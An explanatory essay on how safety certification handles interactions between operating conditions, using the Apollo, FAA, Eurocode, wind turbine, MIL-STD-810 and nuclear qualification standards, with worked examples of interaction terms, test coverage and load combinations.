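# Combined-Condition Testing in Safety Certification, and What It Teaches About Evaluating AI

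## Why separate tests can miss failures from combined conditions

Safety certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or an accredited body, that a design meets stated safety requirements. Aircraft, nuclear plant equipment and solar panels all undergo some form of it. Much of the evidence comes from tests, each run under particular operating conditions, which are variables that affect how a system behaves in use, such as temperature, speed, load, age or an existing fault. In service, these conditions occur together in far more combinations than a test programme can run. Standards writers therefore have to choose which combinations to include, and products have passed every required test and then failed under a combination that the standard left out. People who evaluate AI models now also have to choose which combinations to test.

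### How a requirement becomes a test

US federal regulations require a company seeking approval for an aircraft design to show that the design meets every applicable requirement (eCFR, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*). The company must also tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) its means of compliance, which is the way it showed this, such as a test, analysis or comparison that the FAA accepts. The company runs the tests, and the FAA may run any flight or ground test of its own. To approve the design, the FAA must find that it meets the rules, or that something else in the design makes up for a gap. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so a design can pass every listed test and still not meet the legal standard for approval.

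The FAA writes these rules itself, often with advice. The eCFR's *General Rulemaking Procedures* (2000) describes one standing committee of aviation associations, manufacturers, consumer groups and interested individuals. In other fields, the buyer or a private standards body writes the standard. The US Navy, for example, writes the one for the electronics on its ships.

A laboratory needs numbers to test a requirement such as "the radio must survive launch and landing." *Apollo Experience Report* (Levine and McCarty, 1972) describes how NASA set those numbers for its Moon spacecraft. Engineers exposed full-scale test vehicles to noise at levels taken from wind tunnels and early rocket flights. They measured how hard each equipment bay shook and used those readings as the vibration levels for the parts mounted there. For each part, NASA then approved a document listing the exposures. The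 landing-shock entry for one lunar module radio called for six pulses, each peaking at 15 times the acceleration of gravity. To pass, the radio had to work properly in an operational test.

NASA also added a margin, which is extra severity or strength to cover what the tests leave out. A typical unit went through the equivalent of five factory acceptance tests and two complete missions, although the flight unit would fly only one mission. Passing these tests still did not establish a failure rate. NASA had considered a programme to demonstrate reliability statistically but dropped it because it would have needed at least 15 to 20 times as many test units.

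Apollo engineers applied most test stresses one after another, roughly in the order of a real mission. This is called sequential testing. Simultaneous testing applies the stresses to the same specimen at once, and NASA did this "when practical", most often by combining vacuum with temperature cycling. The difference matters only if the stresses have effects together that they don't have separately.

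### What an interaction is

The word for that extra effect is interaction: the part of the effect of two or more conditions together that the sum of their separate effects does not predict. Let Y be the outcome, for example the percentage of units that fail, and let A and B be two conditions. A alone adds Y(A) − Y(neither). B alone adds Y(B) − Y(neither). Both together add Y(both) − Y(neither). Taking the two separate effects away from the joint effect leaves

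I = Y(both) − Y(A) − Y(B) + Y(neither)

Suppose 1% of units fail in normal use, 2% fail in heat, 2% fail in humidity, and 30% fail in heat and humidity together. Each condition on its own adds one percentage point, so an engineer who adds the effects expects 3% to fail under both conditions. The interaction is the difference between the actual and expected rates, 30 − 3 = 27 percentage points.

Separate tests supply three of the four terms, all but Y(both). Repeating the heat test or the humidity test a thousand more times would give more precise estimates of Y(A) and Y(B) but no information about Y(both). An engineer can estimate Y(both) from physical knowledge or from an assumption, usually that the interaction is small, but cannot check that assumption with data from the separate tests.

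Interactions of this kind are well documented outside engineering. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives lung cancer data in which the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers not exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for smokers not exposed, 0.67% for exposed non-smokers and 4.5% for exposed smokers. The formula gives an interaction of 2.99 percentage points, about two thirds of the risk for exposed smokers.

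The same data show why the scale of measurement needs to be stated. Smoking alone multiplied the risk by about 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. The product of those is more than 50, but the two together multiplied the risk by only 41. The interaction is positive when measured in added cases and negative when measured in ratios. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both factors have any effect, an interaction must appear on at least one of the two scales, so saying only that "there is an interaction" gives little information. They recommend looking at both scales, and consider the additive one more relevant to public health because it measures how many people are affected. Certification authorities have a similar reason to prefer it, since they care how many more units will fail.

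The US Navy produced an early direct measurement of how combined stresses affect equipment. *Combined-Environment Testing of Shipboard Electronic Equipment* (Robinson, 1968) responded to the complaint that equipment kept failing at sea after passing standard laboratory tests, which applied stresses one after another. Robinson tested three amplifier modules under all 27 combinations of three temperatures, three humidities and three vibration levels, ran the full set six times, and fitted an equation to the output power. The equation's three product terms, such as temperature times humidity, represent interactions between the stresses. All three were negative, which means the modules lost more power under combined stress than the separate effects would give.

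The extra loss from combining stresses was small. The modules started at about 1 milliwatt. According to the fitted equation, going from the coolest to the hottest setting, with humidity and vibration at their lowest, lowered this by about 0.54 milliwatts. The interaction between temperature and humidity, the largest over the full tested range, lowered it by a further 0.08. Robinson ranked that interaction last by comparing the effect of one degree with the effect of one unit of vibration, even though the test spanned 72 degrees and only 1.5 units of vibration. Robinson also reported no significance tests and had not yet run the Navy's sequential procedure on the same modules for comparison. The experiment is decent evidence that stresses interact in ordinary electronics, but it does not show that the standard test would have passed a module that the combined test failed.

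### Why nobody can test everything

Robinson could run every combination because there were only three conditions. With eight conditions at three levels each (low, normal and high), there are 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, combinations. At one test a day, running them all would take about 18 years. Twenty conditions at three levels each would give about 3.5 billion combinations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writing about software, calls testing all combinations of inputs "nearly always intractable".

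One-at-a-time testing is an alternative that needs fewer tests. It varies a single condition while all the others stay at a normal value. For n conditions with v levels each, it takes 1 + n(v − 1) tests: one with everything normal, then one for each departure from normal. Here that is 1 + 8 × 2 = 17 tests.

One way to judge what the 17 tests leave out is to count pairs of values, such as "high temperature with low pressure". Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 value combinations, so there are 252 combinations to cover. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues derive the share that one-at-a-time testing covers as (1 + 2(v − 1)) / v², where v is the number of values per condition. With three values, the share is 5/9, or 140 of the 252. Both conditions depart from normal in the other 112, so one-at-a-time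 testing cannot reveal an interaction between two abnormal conditions.

| Test plan for eight conditions at three levels | Tests | Pairs of values covered, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything low, then everything normal, then everything high | 3 | 84 |
| One condition at a time | 17 | 140 |
| Every combination of lows and highs | 256 | 112 |
| Every combination | 6,561 | 252 |

The 256 tests that use only lows and highs cover exactly the 112 pairs that the 17 tests miss. Running both plans would cover every pair and take 273 tests. It would still leave 6,288 of the full combinations untested, and any of them could cause a failure that occurs only when three or more conditions have particular values.

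One-at-a-time testing has done better in practice than this count might suggest. Kuhn and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted 128 faults in five programs. One-at-a-time tests found as many of the faults as larger test sets designed to cover every pair. This is partly because many pairs include a normal value, and one-at-a-time tests cover those pairs. With only two levels per condition, they cover three quarters of all pairs, however many conditions there are. The method is a reasonable choice when most faults need only one unusual value to trigger them, but a poor one when the dangerous faults need two.

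### When testing the extremes is enough

Engineers often try to avoid testing every combination by testing only the worst case, assuming that a product that survives the extremes will survive anything milder. A corner test sets every varied condition to one of its extreme values. The name comes from picturing the envelope, the region of combined conditions within which the product must be shown to be safe, as a box with one dimension for each condition.

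The reasoning is sound if the failure rate only rises or only falls as any single condition changes while the others stay fixed. From any combination inside the box, we can then move the first condition to whichever end has the higher failure rate, keeping the others fixed. No point along that line is worse than that end, so the move can't lower the failure rate. Repeating this for each remaining condition brings us to a corner with a failure rate at least as high as where we started. So no point inside the box is worse than the worst corner.

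This argument still holds when conditions interact. The table below gives invented failure rates for two designs. Design A has the 27-point interaction from the earlier example, and it still fails most often at the corner with severe heat and severe humidity. Design B's failure rate peaks in the middle.

| Humidity | A: no heat | A: moderate heat | A: severe heat | B: no heat | B: moderate heat | B: severe heat |
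|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Moderate | 1.5% | 8% | 15% | 2% | **30%** | 5% |
| Severe | 2% | 15% | **30%** | 2% | 5% | 3% |

If normal use means no heat and no humidity, one-at-a-time tests show at most 2% failures in either design. Corner tests reveal the problem in Design A. In Design B they show failure rates of 1%, 2%, 2% and 3%, so the interaction formula gives 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. An engineer with only these results would conclude that heat and humidity do not interact, even though 30% of units fail under moderate amounts of both. To distinguish a design with a hidden peak from one without, the engineer needs either knowledge of the physics or tests at points in between.

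Even where the assumption holds, corner testing can require many tests. One corner is enough if engineers know which direction is worse for each condition and that direction never changes. If the worse direction for one condition depends on the others, they may need to test every corner, and eight conditions have 256 corners.

By Levine and McCarty's account, the most severe environment for Apollo's lunar module radio was not the most severe in absolute terms. The radio passed its tests in hard vacuum, seemingly the harshest pressure a spacecraft can meet. NASA then realised that the radio had to work at somewhat higher pressures, because it sat outside the pressurised cabin but beneath the module's outer skin. Thin gas at these intermediate pressures can carry a corona discharge, a leakage of current through ionised gas, while a near-perfect vacuum contains too little gas for one. The radio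 failed when retested, and engineers fixed it by pressurising the unit. The ice that starved the engines of British Airways Flight 38 of fuel in 2008 also formed in conditions that were not the coldest the aircraft might have met.

Analysis can cover some of the conditions that physical tests leave out. The lunar module's landing gear could touch down with too many combinations of speed, attitude and rotation rate to cover with drop tests. NASA calculated more than 40,000 load cases and used 21 drop tests to confirm the calculations at selected points. Certification therefore relied mainly on the calculations, and Levine and McCarty note that approval by analysis took at least as much review as approval by test.

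### How standards choose, and how they change

Standards differ in how they choose which combinations to consider. Building codes combine loads such as wind and snow according to how likely they are to be severe at the same time. Other standards apply the stresses that one unit is expected to meet from factory to retirement, as NASA did with its acceptance tests and missions. A rule may instead require a test at the "most critical condition" and leave the manufacturer to identify and justify that condition. For natural hazards, regulators can use an envelope drawn around combinations that researchers have recorded in the field. Software testers measure t-way coverage, the share of all value combinations of any t factors that appears in at least one test. The 17 tests above have a 2-way coverage of 56%.

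When a failure exposes a combination of conditions that the standard missed, the FAA can respond in three ways under US aviation law. It can amend the general requirements, normally after publishing a proposal and answering public comments. It can issue an airworthiness directive, which the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002) defines as a legally binding order to inspect, change or restrict aircraft or engines already in service, issued when the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other products of the same design are likely to share. It can also set a special condition, which is a requirement for one design whose novel features the general rules do not cover.

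A new aircraft design ordinarily has to meet the requirements in force on the day its maker applied for approval, so an amended rule mostly affects later designs, and an aircraft that the FAA approved under the old rule can keep flying under it. Sometimes the FAA also imposes new requirements on companies that already hold approvals. A special regulation in 2001 required those with approvals for large turbine-powered airliners to review their fuel tank systems again and develop any design changes the review showed were necessary. More often, the FAA requires fixes to the existing fleet through a directive. Once the deadline for the work has passed, an operator commits a separate violation each time it flies an aircraft that does not comply.

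## Buildings and wind turbines: combining loads by probability

A building has to carry its own weight, the load on its floors, snow on its roof and the pressure of the wind. Engineers can't produce a once-in-50-years snowfall and a gale to test a finished building, so they show compliance mostly by calculation. The structural code, the standard that governs these calculations, lists combinations of loads. For each combination, the engineer works out the force on every beam and column and checks that the part is strong enough to bear it.

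### Why codes do not add the worst loads together

The most cautious method would add the worst snow, the worst wind and the worst floor load. When all the loads push the same way, this is the worst corner of the envelope, but the building would almost never meet it. *Codification and load combination factors* (Köhler and Sørensen, 2024) gives the usual definition of the worst wind or snow load as the value that the yearly maximum has a 2% chance of exceeding, which happens once in 50 years on average. If snow and wind are independent, both exceed those values in the same year about once in 2,500 years (0.02 × 0.02). Even then, the two peaks would probably fall on different days.

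The chance of an overlap also depends on how long each load lasts. *Statistical Combination of Extreme Loads* (1977) treated loads as random processes, each with its own rate of occurrence, intensity and duration. If two independent loads occur λ1 and λ2 times a year and last d1 and d2 years each time, they overlap about λ1 × λ2 × (d1 + d2) times a year. Suppose heavy snow lies on a roof for 14 days once in ten years, and a one-day gale comes once in ten years. They overlap 0.1 × 0.1 × 15/365 times a year, or about once in 2,400 years.

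In 1970 the engineer Carl Turkstra proposed a simple rule for combining loads. *LRFD for Geotech* (2007), a note on the US highway bridge code, explains that the rule rests on the observation that when one load is extreme, the others are often near their averages. The engineer takes each load in turn at its lifetime maximum, adds the others at an ordinary value, and designs for the largest of these sums. Eight variable loads therefore need only eight sums, compared with the 256 possible combinations of high and low extremes for eight conditions.

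US steel design follows the same pattern. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) describes it as combining one transient load at its lifetime maximum with the others at their "arbitrary point-in-time" values. Older practice instead accounted for the low chance of loads peaking together by allowing the stress in the steel to be one third higher than normal. AISC warns that using both the reduced loads and the higher stress violates the code, because it allows for the same low chance twice.

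Turkstra's rule can underestimate the true maximum, because the largest total may come when no single load is at its peak. Suppose a roof carries 3 units of snow and 0.5 of wind on the day of deepest snow, and 0.5 of snow and 2 of wind on the windiest day. The rule gives the larger total, 3.5. If another storm brings 2.4 of snow and 1.6 of wind, the roof has to carry 4.0. When the engineer uses the companion loads actually present at each peak, the rule can never overestimate the maximum, since each sum is a total that the roof carried at some moment. Code writers can compensate for the underestimate by setting the companion loads above their averages. *Combination of Various Load Processes* (1981) offers a more exact method, which calculates an upper bound on how often the combined load rises past a given level and so errs on the safe side.

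### The Eurocode combination

EN 1990 is the European standard that sets out the basis of structural design. Structural Basics' *What Are Load Combinations And How To Calculate Them?* gives its basic combination, which for one permanent load and several variable loads is

E = γG·G + γQ·Q1 + γQ·ψ0,2·Q2 + γQ·ψ0,3·Q3 + …

G is the permanent load, mainly the weight of the building. Q1 is the leading variable load, which the engineer takes at full value, and Q2, Q3 and so on are the accompanying variable loads. The partial factors γG and γQ add a margin for uncertainty. Each companion factor ψ0 reduces an accompanying load because it is unlikely to peak at the same time as the leading one. The engineer repeats the sum, taking each variable load in turn as the leading one.

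Suppose a column carries a permanent load of 10, a snow load of 3 and a wind load of 2, all in the same unit. The partial factors are 1.35 for permanent load and 1.5 for variable loads, and the companion factors are 0.5 for snow and 0.6 for wind.

| Combination | Permanent | Snow | Wind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow leading | 1.35 × 10 = 13.5 | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.8 | **19.8** |
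| Wind leading | 1.35 × 10 = 13.5 | 1.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 2.25 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 18.75 |
| Both at full value | 1.35 × 10 = 13.5 | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 21 |

The engineer designs the column for 19.8, which is 6% less than full addition would require. The reduction is small because most of the load is permanent. With a permanent load of 2, as under a light steel roof, the total would be 9.0 instead of 10.2, a reduction of 12%.

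*Steel Buildings in Europe* confirms these factors as the recommended values in the first generation of the Eurocodes, though each country can set its own in a national annex. It also lists a reduction factor of 0.85 for the permanent load, which applies in an alternative form of the combination. Using this factor would lower the column's design load to about 17.8, a bigger change than the companion factor makes. According to StruSoft's *Second generation Eurocode changes in load combinations*, which describes a working draft, the second generation keeps companion factors but has more detailed values for roofs, stairs, balconies and construction loads, so engineers will have more combinations to check.

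Codes could instead multiply the sum of all the variable loads by a single reduction factor. Turkstra (1980) compared the two approaches and concluded that companion factors are preferable. A single factor can give too low a total when one load dominates. If snow contributes 4.5 and wind 0.3, a factor of 0.75 on their sum gives 3.6, which is less than the snow load alone.

The American standard ASCE 7 also uses companion loads. When snow leads, the 2022 edition, ASCE 7-22, uses the combination 1.2D + 1.0S + 0.5W, where D is the permanent load, S the snow and W the wind. The standard defines S and W as rarer, more severe loads than the Eurocode does, so much of the margin is already in the loads. Putting 10, 3 and 2 into this formula would therefore give a misleadingly low answer.

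### How code writers set the factors

Code writers choose the factors by reliability calibration. They assign probability distributions to the strength R of a structure and the load effect E on it, and count the structure as failed when E exceeds R. They express the probability of failure, Pf, as a reliability index β through the formula Pf = Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A higher β means a safer structure. They start with trial factors and design a range of typical structures that only just satisfy the code. They then calculate β for each structure and adjust the factors until the values are close to a target.

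The first-generation EN 1990 sets an annual target reliability index of 4.7 for ordinary buildings, a calculated failure probability of about 1 in 770,000 a year. The target for wind turbines is 3.3, or about 1 in 2,000. *Safety Factors* (Sørensen and Toft, 2014) explains the background to this target. It is lower because a turbine collapse seldom kills anyone and the main loss is money. These probabilities apply to a structure with no strength to spare and exclude gross mistakes in design or construction.

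One set of factors cannot give every structure the same β, as US snow loads show. Earlier editions of ASCE 7 multiplied each place's 50-year snow load by 1.6. According to STRUCTURE magazine, this made buildings safer in some parts of the country than in others, because a 50-year load doesn't show how much heavier a rarer snowfall would be. For ASCE 7-22, researchers calculated the load each place needs to reach the target reliability, and the factor fell from 1.6 to 1.0. In a comparison of 65 locations in STRUCTURE magazine's *Snow and Rain Loads in ASCE 7-22*, the new factored roof loads averaged 12% higher than the old ones, and most were between 9% lower and 30% higher.

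The accuracy of calibration is limited by the data on the loads. Köhler and Sørensen, writing about the revision of the Eurocodes, call the evidence "not very consistent". They point out that codes divide a country into zones by the size of the snow or wind load but ignore how its year-to-year variability differs from place to place. That variability determines how far a rarer load exceeds the 50-year load.

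### When loads arrive together

Companion factors well below 1 make sense only if the loads are close to independent. The probability of two events together is P(A) × P(B given A), and engineers can replace the second term with P(B) only if A does not affect the chance of B. The snow and the gale in the earlier example overlapped about once in 2,400 years. If both can occur only in the three winter months, they overlap about once in 600 years. If heavy snow is on the roof during one gale in ten, they overlap once in 100 years, even though neither is more common than before.

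In January 2012, heavy rain in the north of the Netherlands filled the inland waterways while a storm surge raised the level of the North Sea. The region normally drains surplus water into the sea at low tide, but the surge prevented this for five tides in a row, and the inland water rose almost to flood level. Neither the rain nor the surge was very extreme on its own. Storms that push the sea against that coast also bring rain, so an engineer who multiplied the two separate probabilities would have underestimated the danger. Turkstra's rule would also have been a poor guide, because it pairs an extreme surge with ordinary rain, or extreme rain with an ordinary sea level.

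Design standards can account for correlation between loads by making one load depend on the other. BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, reproduces the table of load cases from the international standard for offshore wind turbines. Many of these cases use the wave height expected at the given wind speed, so cases with stronger winds also have higher waves.

### Wind turbines: pairing a fault with a wind

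Loads on a wind turbine depend on what the turbine is doing as well as on the weather. The same gust can bend the tower much more if the turbine loses its grid connection and has to shut down at that moment. The main design standard, IEC 61400-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a set of design load cases (DLCs). DTU's *The IEC 61400-1 turbine safety standard* explains that each case combines a mode of operation, a wind condition and a type of load. The current edition, IEC's *Wind energy generation systems* (2025), has cases for power production, faults, start-up, shutdown, parking and maintenance.

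Here too, designers show compliance mainly by calculation. *Design Load Basis for onshore turbines* (Hansen, Thomsen and colleagues, 2015) turns the third edition of the standard into a full plan for research at the Technical University of Denmark. The plan has 1,880 computer simulations covering 259 hours of simulated operation. The table shows five of the plan's cases. The load factor multiplies the calculated load, as the Eurocode's γQ does.

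| Load case | State of the turbine | Wind | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLC 2.1 | Producing power, then loses the grid | Normal turbulence | 1.35 |
| DLC 2.3 | Producing power, then loses the grid | Extreme gust | 1.1 |
| DLC 6.1 | Parked, within 8° of facing the wind | 50-year wind | 1.35 |
| DLC 6.2 | Parked, without grid power | 50-year wind from any direction | 1.1 |
| DLC 7.1 | Parked, with the rotor locked | 1-year wind from any direction | 1.1 |

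The standard aims at loads that occur about once in 50 years. *Probabilistic Design Methods for Gust-Based Loads on Wind Turbines* (2024) gives the formula for matching a fault with a wind. If a fault occurs λE times a year and the wind is above some level for a fraction PN of the time, the fault occurs in such wind λE × PN times a year. For the combination to occur once in 50 years, the designer needs

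PN = 1 / (50 × λE)

The designer therefore has to combine more common faults with rarer winds. A fault that occurs once a year is combined with a wind speed exceeded at the site 2% of the time, or about 175 hours a year. A fault that occurs 100 times a year is combined with a wind speed exceeded for less than two hours a year. A fault that occurs once in 50 years does not have to be combined with unusual wind.

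DLC 2.3 combines a grid failure with a sudden gust, in which the wind dips, rises sharply and dips again within 10.5 seconds. The size of the gust was originally calculated for start-ups and shutdowns, as the strongest gust likely to coincide with one of them in 50 years. Electrical faults are rarer than shutdowns, so a fault and a gust of this size coincide less than once in 50 years. To account for this, the standard keeps the same gust but lowers the load factor from 1.35 to 1.1.

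The designer simulates the gust at three wind speeds and, under guidance from the certification body DNV, starts the grid failure at three moments: when the wind is lowest, when it is rising fastest and when it peaks. *Probabilistic Design Methods for Gust-Based Loads on Wind Turbines* describes such a calculation for a 5-megawatt turbine. Bending at the base of the tower was greatest when the grid failed at the peak of the gust, at the highest wind speed in which the turbine operates.

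A 2010 amendment, IEC (2010), allows another method for the same load case. The designer simulates the fault 12 times at each wind speed in normal turbulence. The design load is the average of the 12 peak loads plus three standard deviations, multiplied by 1.35. For the 5-megawatt turbine, the gust method required a tower base about 36% stronger than this one did. Both methods comply with the standard, so the result can depend heavily on how the designer represents the conditions, even when the standard specifies which ones to combine.

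Neither method uses the turbine's actual fault rate. The 2024 analysis found that using it could save 5–10% of the steel for turbines with one to ten electrical faults a year, while still meeting the reliability target. The analysis covered only yielding of the steel at the tower base, not buckling. The real design of that tower was also stronger than any of the methods required, which suggests that other load cases or kinds of failure determined its thickness. IEC (2025) has since published a technical specification with methods for this kind of probabilistic design, although IEC 61400-1 remains the governing standard.

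All these methods for DLC 2.3 assume that faults are independent of the weather. If grid failures are five times as frequent in strong wind as they are on average, a combination that the designer expects once in 50 years will occur once in 10 years.

DLC 6.2 avoids this problem by assuming that the grid fails during the 50-year storm. In DLC 6.1, a parked turbine still has power and can turn to face the wind. Without power it may be unable to turn, so Hansen and colleagues simulate the storm from 24 directions, 15 degrees apart. Severe storms bring down power lines, which is a good reason to combine a grid failure with the 50-year wind. If the two were independent, the formula would pair the failure with a milder wind. A storm is much less likely to lock a turbine's rotor than to cut its power, and DLC 7.1 combines a locked rotor with a wind that occurs about once a year.

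## Military and nuclear equipment: stresses applied together or in sequence

Engineers can put a small piece of equipment, such as a radio, in a chamber that heats, humidifies and shakes it at the same time. This lets them measure the joint effect of several stresses, the term Y(both) in the interaction formula, which they can't do for snow and wind on a building because it is too large to test. The US military has a test method for combined stresses. Under most standards for aircraft electronics and for safety equipment in nuclear plants, engineers still apply stresses separately or one after another.

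### The case for combined tests

MIL-STD-810 is the US military's standard for environmental tests. For *Background Study and Selection Criteria Analysis of MIL-STD-810C*, Hamilton and Plotkin (1978) reviewed the thirteen climatic tests then in force and interviewed about 70 people in the armed forces, other agencies and industry. Only two tests were designed to combine stresses: temperature with altitude, and temperature with humidity and altitude. The humidity test was in effect also a combined test, because laboratories ran it at high temperature.

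In one of their examples, two separate tests can both miss a failure. Thin air carries heat away poorly, and the standard listed weaker cooling among the effects of low pressure. Yet laboratories ran the low-pressure test at room temperature. A unit that overheats only in hot, thin air could pass both that test and the high-temperature test at normal pressure. The combined temperature and altitude test might catch the fault, but the standard gave no guidance on when to require it.

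The usual objection to combined tests was that if a unit fails one, the engineer doesn't know which stress caused the failure. Hamilton and Plotkin replied that a test programme can start with single stresses and work up to combinations. A unit that passes all the single-stress tests still needs the combined test, because the stresses may interact. If it fails, engineers may have to repeat the single-stress tests to find the cause.

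To reduce testing, they also proposed that a unit that passes a combined test need not take single tests of the same severity. This works only if adding a second stress never makes the first one easier to survive. Heat can dry out a circuit board, for instance, so a unit that survives humid heat could still fail in humid cold.

The standard recommended an order for the tests without explaining why, so test planners could not tell whether to run two tests close together, so that damage from the first would carry into the second, or far apart. Some interviewees said that the worst case is not always the most extreme value. Others said that equipment that failed a test usually received a waiver. Better combined tests would have done little for reliability if the services kept accepting equipment that failed them.

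### Building a combined test from a mission

Since revision D, MIL-STD-810 has called for tests tailored to the conditions each piece of equipment will meet during its service life. The current edition, the US Military's *Environmental Engineering Considerations and Laboratory Tests* (2022), is revision H with one set of changes. Its Method 520 combines temperature, humidity, vibration, altitude and electrical power.

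The engineer starts with a life-cycle profile, a description of what will happen to the equipment from the factory to the end of its life. From this the engineer picks typical and demanding missions, divides each one into phases, and works out which conditions occur together in each phase. The chamber then runs through the phases in order. An invented profile for a radio in a transport aircraft might look like this:

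| Phase | Air around the radio | Humidity | Altitude | Vibration | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked overnight in the cold | −40 °C | Low | Ground | None | Off |
| Start-up | −40 °C | Low | Ground | Low | On, low voltage |
| Climb | −30 °C | Low | Rising | High | Normal |
| Cruise | −20 °C | Low | 10 km | Moderate | Normal |
| Descent to a tropical airport | Rising to 35 °C | High | Falling | Moderate | Normal |
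| Parked in the sun | 55 °C | Moderate | Ground | None | On, high voltage |

During the descent, warm, wet air reaches the radio while it is still cold from the cruise, so water condenses on its circuits. A humidity test at a steady temperature would not cause this condensation.

A mission profile leaves out most of the possible combinations. Five conditions at three levels each have 243 combinations and 90 pairs of values. Each phase can cover ten pairs, so six phases cover at most 60 of the 90, a 2-way coverage of 67%. The engineer assumes that the radio will not encounter the omitted combinations, or will encounter them too rarely to matter. This assumption may fail if the aircraft takes on a new role or if the radio is installed in another aircraft.

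Method 520 therefore does not automatically replace the separate tests. The mission above holds the radio at 55 °C for perhaps an hour, while a high-temperature test might hold it at 70 °C for days. Passing the milder combined test is little evidence that the radio would pass the harsher single one. Gunfire and hard landings also need separate tests because they are brief and rare. Repeating them in every test cycle would expose the radio to far more of them than occur in service.

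### Order effects in the Navy's factorial experiment

Robinson's equation, fitted to data from the shipboard amplifiers, suggested that temperature, humidity and vibration interact. The evidence looks weaker in the individual readings, which also show how the order of tests can distort a combined experiment.

Robinson kept the same three modules in the chamber throughout a run and gave each combination an hour to settle. The results tables list the combinations in a different order for each run, apparently the order in which they were tested. The six rows below come from the middle of the first run, all at 93% humidity. Vibration is measured in g, the acceleration of gravity. The modules started at about 1 milliwatt.

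| Temperature | Vibration | Module 1 (mW) | Module 2 (mW) | Module 3 (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 0.5 g | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 50 °C | 1.25 g | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 50 °C | 2 g | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 30 °C | 2 g | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 30 °C | 1.25 g | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 30 °C | 0.5 g | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the last three rows, all in humid air, module 2's output rose from 0.16 milliwatts at 2 g to 0.88 at 0.5 g. It is more likely that the modules were still recovering from three hours of hot, wet air as the vibration happened to fall than that vibration does great harm in humid air. In the fourth and sixth runs, where the modules reached the same three combinations from cooler ones, each module's output varied by no more than 0.06 milliwatts across the vibration levels. The equation has no term for conditions in the preceding hours, so some of the recovery from hot,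 wet air would appear in it as an effect of vibration.

The interaction between heat and humidity also varies from run to run. Its average across the three modules, calculated by applying the interaction formula to the highest and lowest temperature and humidity at the lowest vibration, is −0.08 milliwatts in the first run, +0.02 in the fourth and −0.02 in the sixth. The interaction also differs between modules. In the first run, the three values are +0.11, −0.32 and −0.04, and without module 2 the average would be slightly positive.

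Robinson's equation accounted for about 82% of the variation in the readings (a correlation of 0.906), but it used only nine of the 26 possible terms and left out every term in which all three stresses act together. The experiment shows clearly that heat weakens these amplifiers, but to separate interactions from the after-effects of earlier treatments, Robinson would have needed to randomise the order, let the modules recover between treatments or use fresh ones.

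### Fixed tests for aircraft electronics

Civil aviation relies on DO-160, a set of environmental tests for airborne equipment published by RTCA, a US standards body. In *RTCA Document DO-160 versions D, E, F, and G* (2011), the FAA accepts four versions for showing compliance with certain airworthiness requirements and strongly encourages the use of version G for new equipment.

DO-160 sorts test conditions into severity categories, and its procedures mostly apply one stress at a time. Fixed tests suit a maker that sells the same instrument for many types of aircraft, because no single mission determines which stresses to combine. They also make results easy to compare between products. However, the aircraft manufacturer has to look for harmful combinations itself when it installs the instrument.

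DO-160G dates from December 2010. In June 2026 RTCA was still selling it and listed its successor, DO-160H, as upcoming. RTCA (2025) planned to publish DO-160H in September 2026. The committee worked through more than 2,000 comments on the draft and revised all 26 sections. Among the changes, RTCA highlights a common format for test reports, a simpler section on power input and the removal of obsolete fire tests, none of which adds a combined-stress test. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-14H* (2025) invited comments on the European counterpart in November 2025.

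### What the US nuclear rule requires

A cable or pressure sensor inside a nuclear reactor building may sit in warmth and low-level radiation for 40 years and then have to work during an accident, in steam, intense radiation and chemical spray. Nobody can stage a reactor accident to test such equipment, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plant owners to qualify it, which means showing that it would still work at the end of its life in the worst accident for which it is needed.

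The rule is section 50.49 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. The eCFR's *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants* sets out what a qualification programme must include:

| Subject | What the programme must take into account |
|---|---|
| Temperature and pressure | How both change over time, at the equipment's location, in the most severe accident for which it is needed |
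| Humidity | Humidity during accidents |
| Chemicals | Spray at least as severe as the plant's most demanding mode of operation would produce |
| Radiation | The dose from a full working life plus the accident dose, including dose-rate effects |
| Ageing | Natural or artificial ageing of test specimens to their end-of-life condition |
| Submergence | Flooding, if water could cover the equipment |
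| Synergistic effects | Interactions "believed to have a significant effect on equipment performance" |
| Margins | Extra severity for uncertainty that nobody has quantified |

The rule requires equipment to withstand an accident even when it is old. If a fault in the spray system could make the chemicals harsher, the owner must assume the worst result of one such fault, but not of two at once. The rule also excludes earthquakes, which other requirements cover, and equipment in places that would stay about as mild in an accident as in normal operation.

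The clause on synergistic effects requires the owner to consider an interaction only if someone believes it is significant. Separate tests cannot supply evidence for that belief, so the clause works best for interactions that researchers already know about. For example, in a discussion of digital safety systems, the NRC calls high temperature together with high humidity "potentially risk-significant". It leaves smoke out of the tests because the state of the art did not support including it, and relies on existing fire protection rules instead.

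An owner can qualify equipment by testing an identical item, testing a similar one with supporting analysis, using operating experience with supporting analysis, or combining analysis with partial tests, but not by analysis alone.

### Ageing, radiation, earthquake and steam on one specimen

IEEE 323, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, turns these requirements into a sequence of tests. The laboratory ages a specimen, irradiates it, shakes it as an earthquake would and then exposes it to steam like that in a reactor accident. The specimen must still work at the end. The same specimen goes through every test because damage accumulates. Heat and radiation can make a cable's insulation brittle, an earthquake can crack it, and steam can then reach the conductor. Testing each stress on a different new cable might miss this failure, because each cable might survive the one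 stress it faced.

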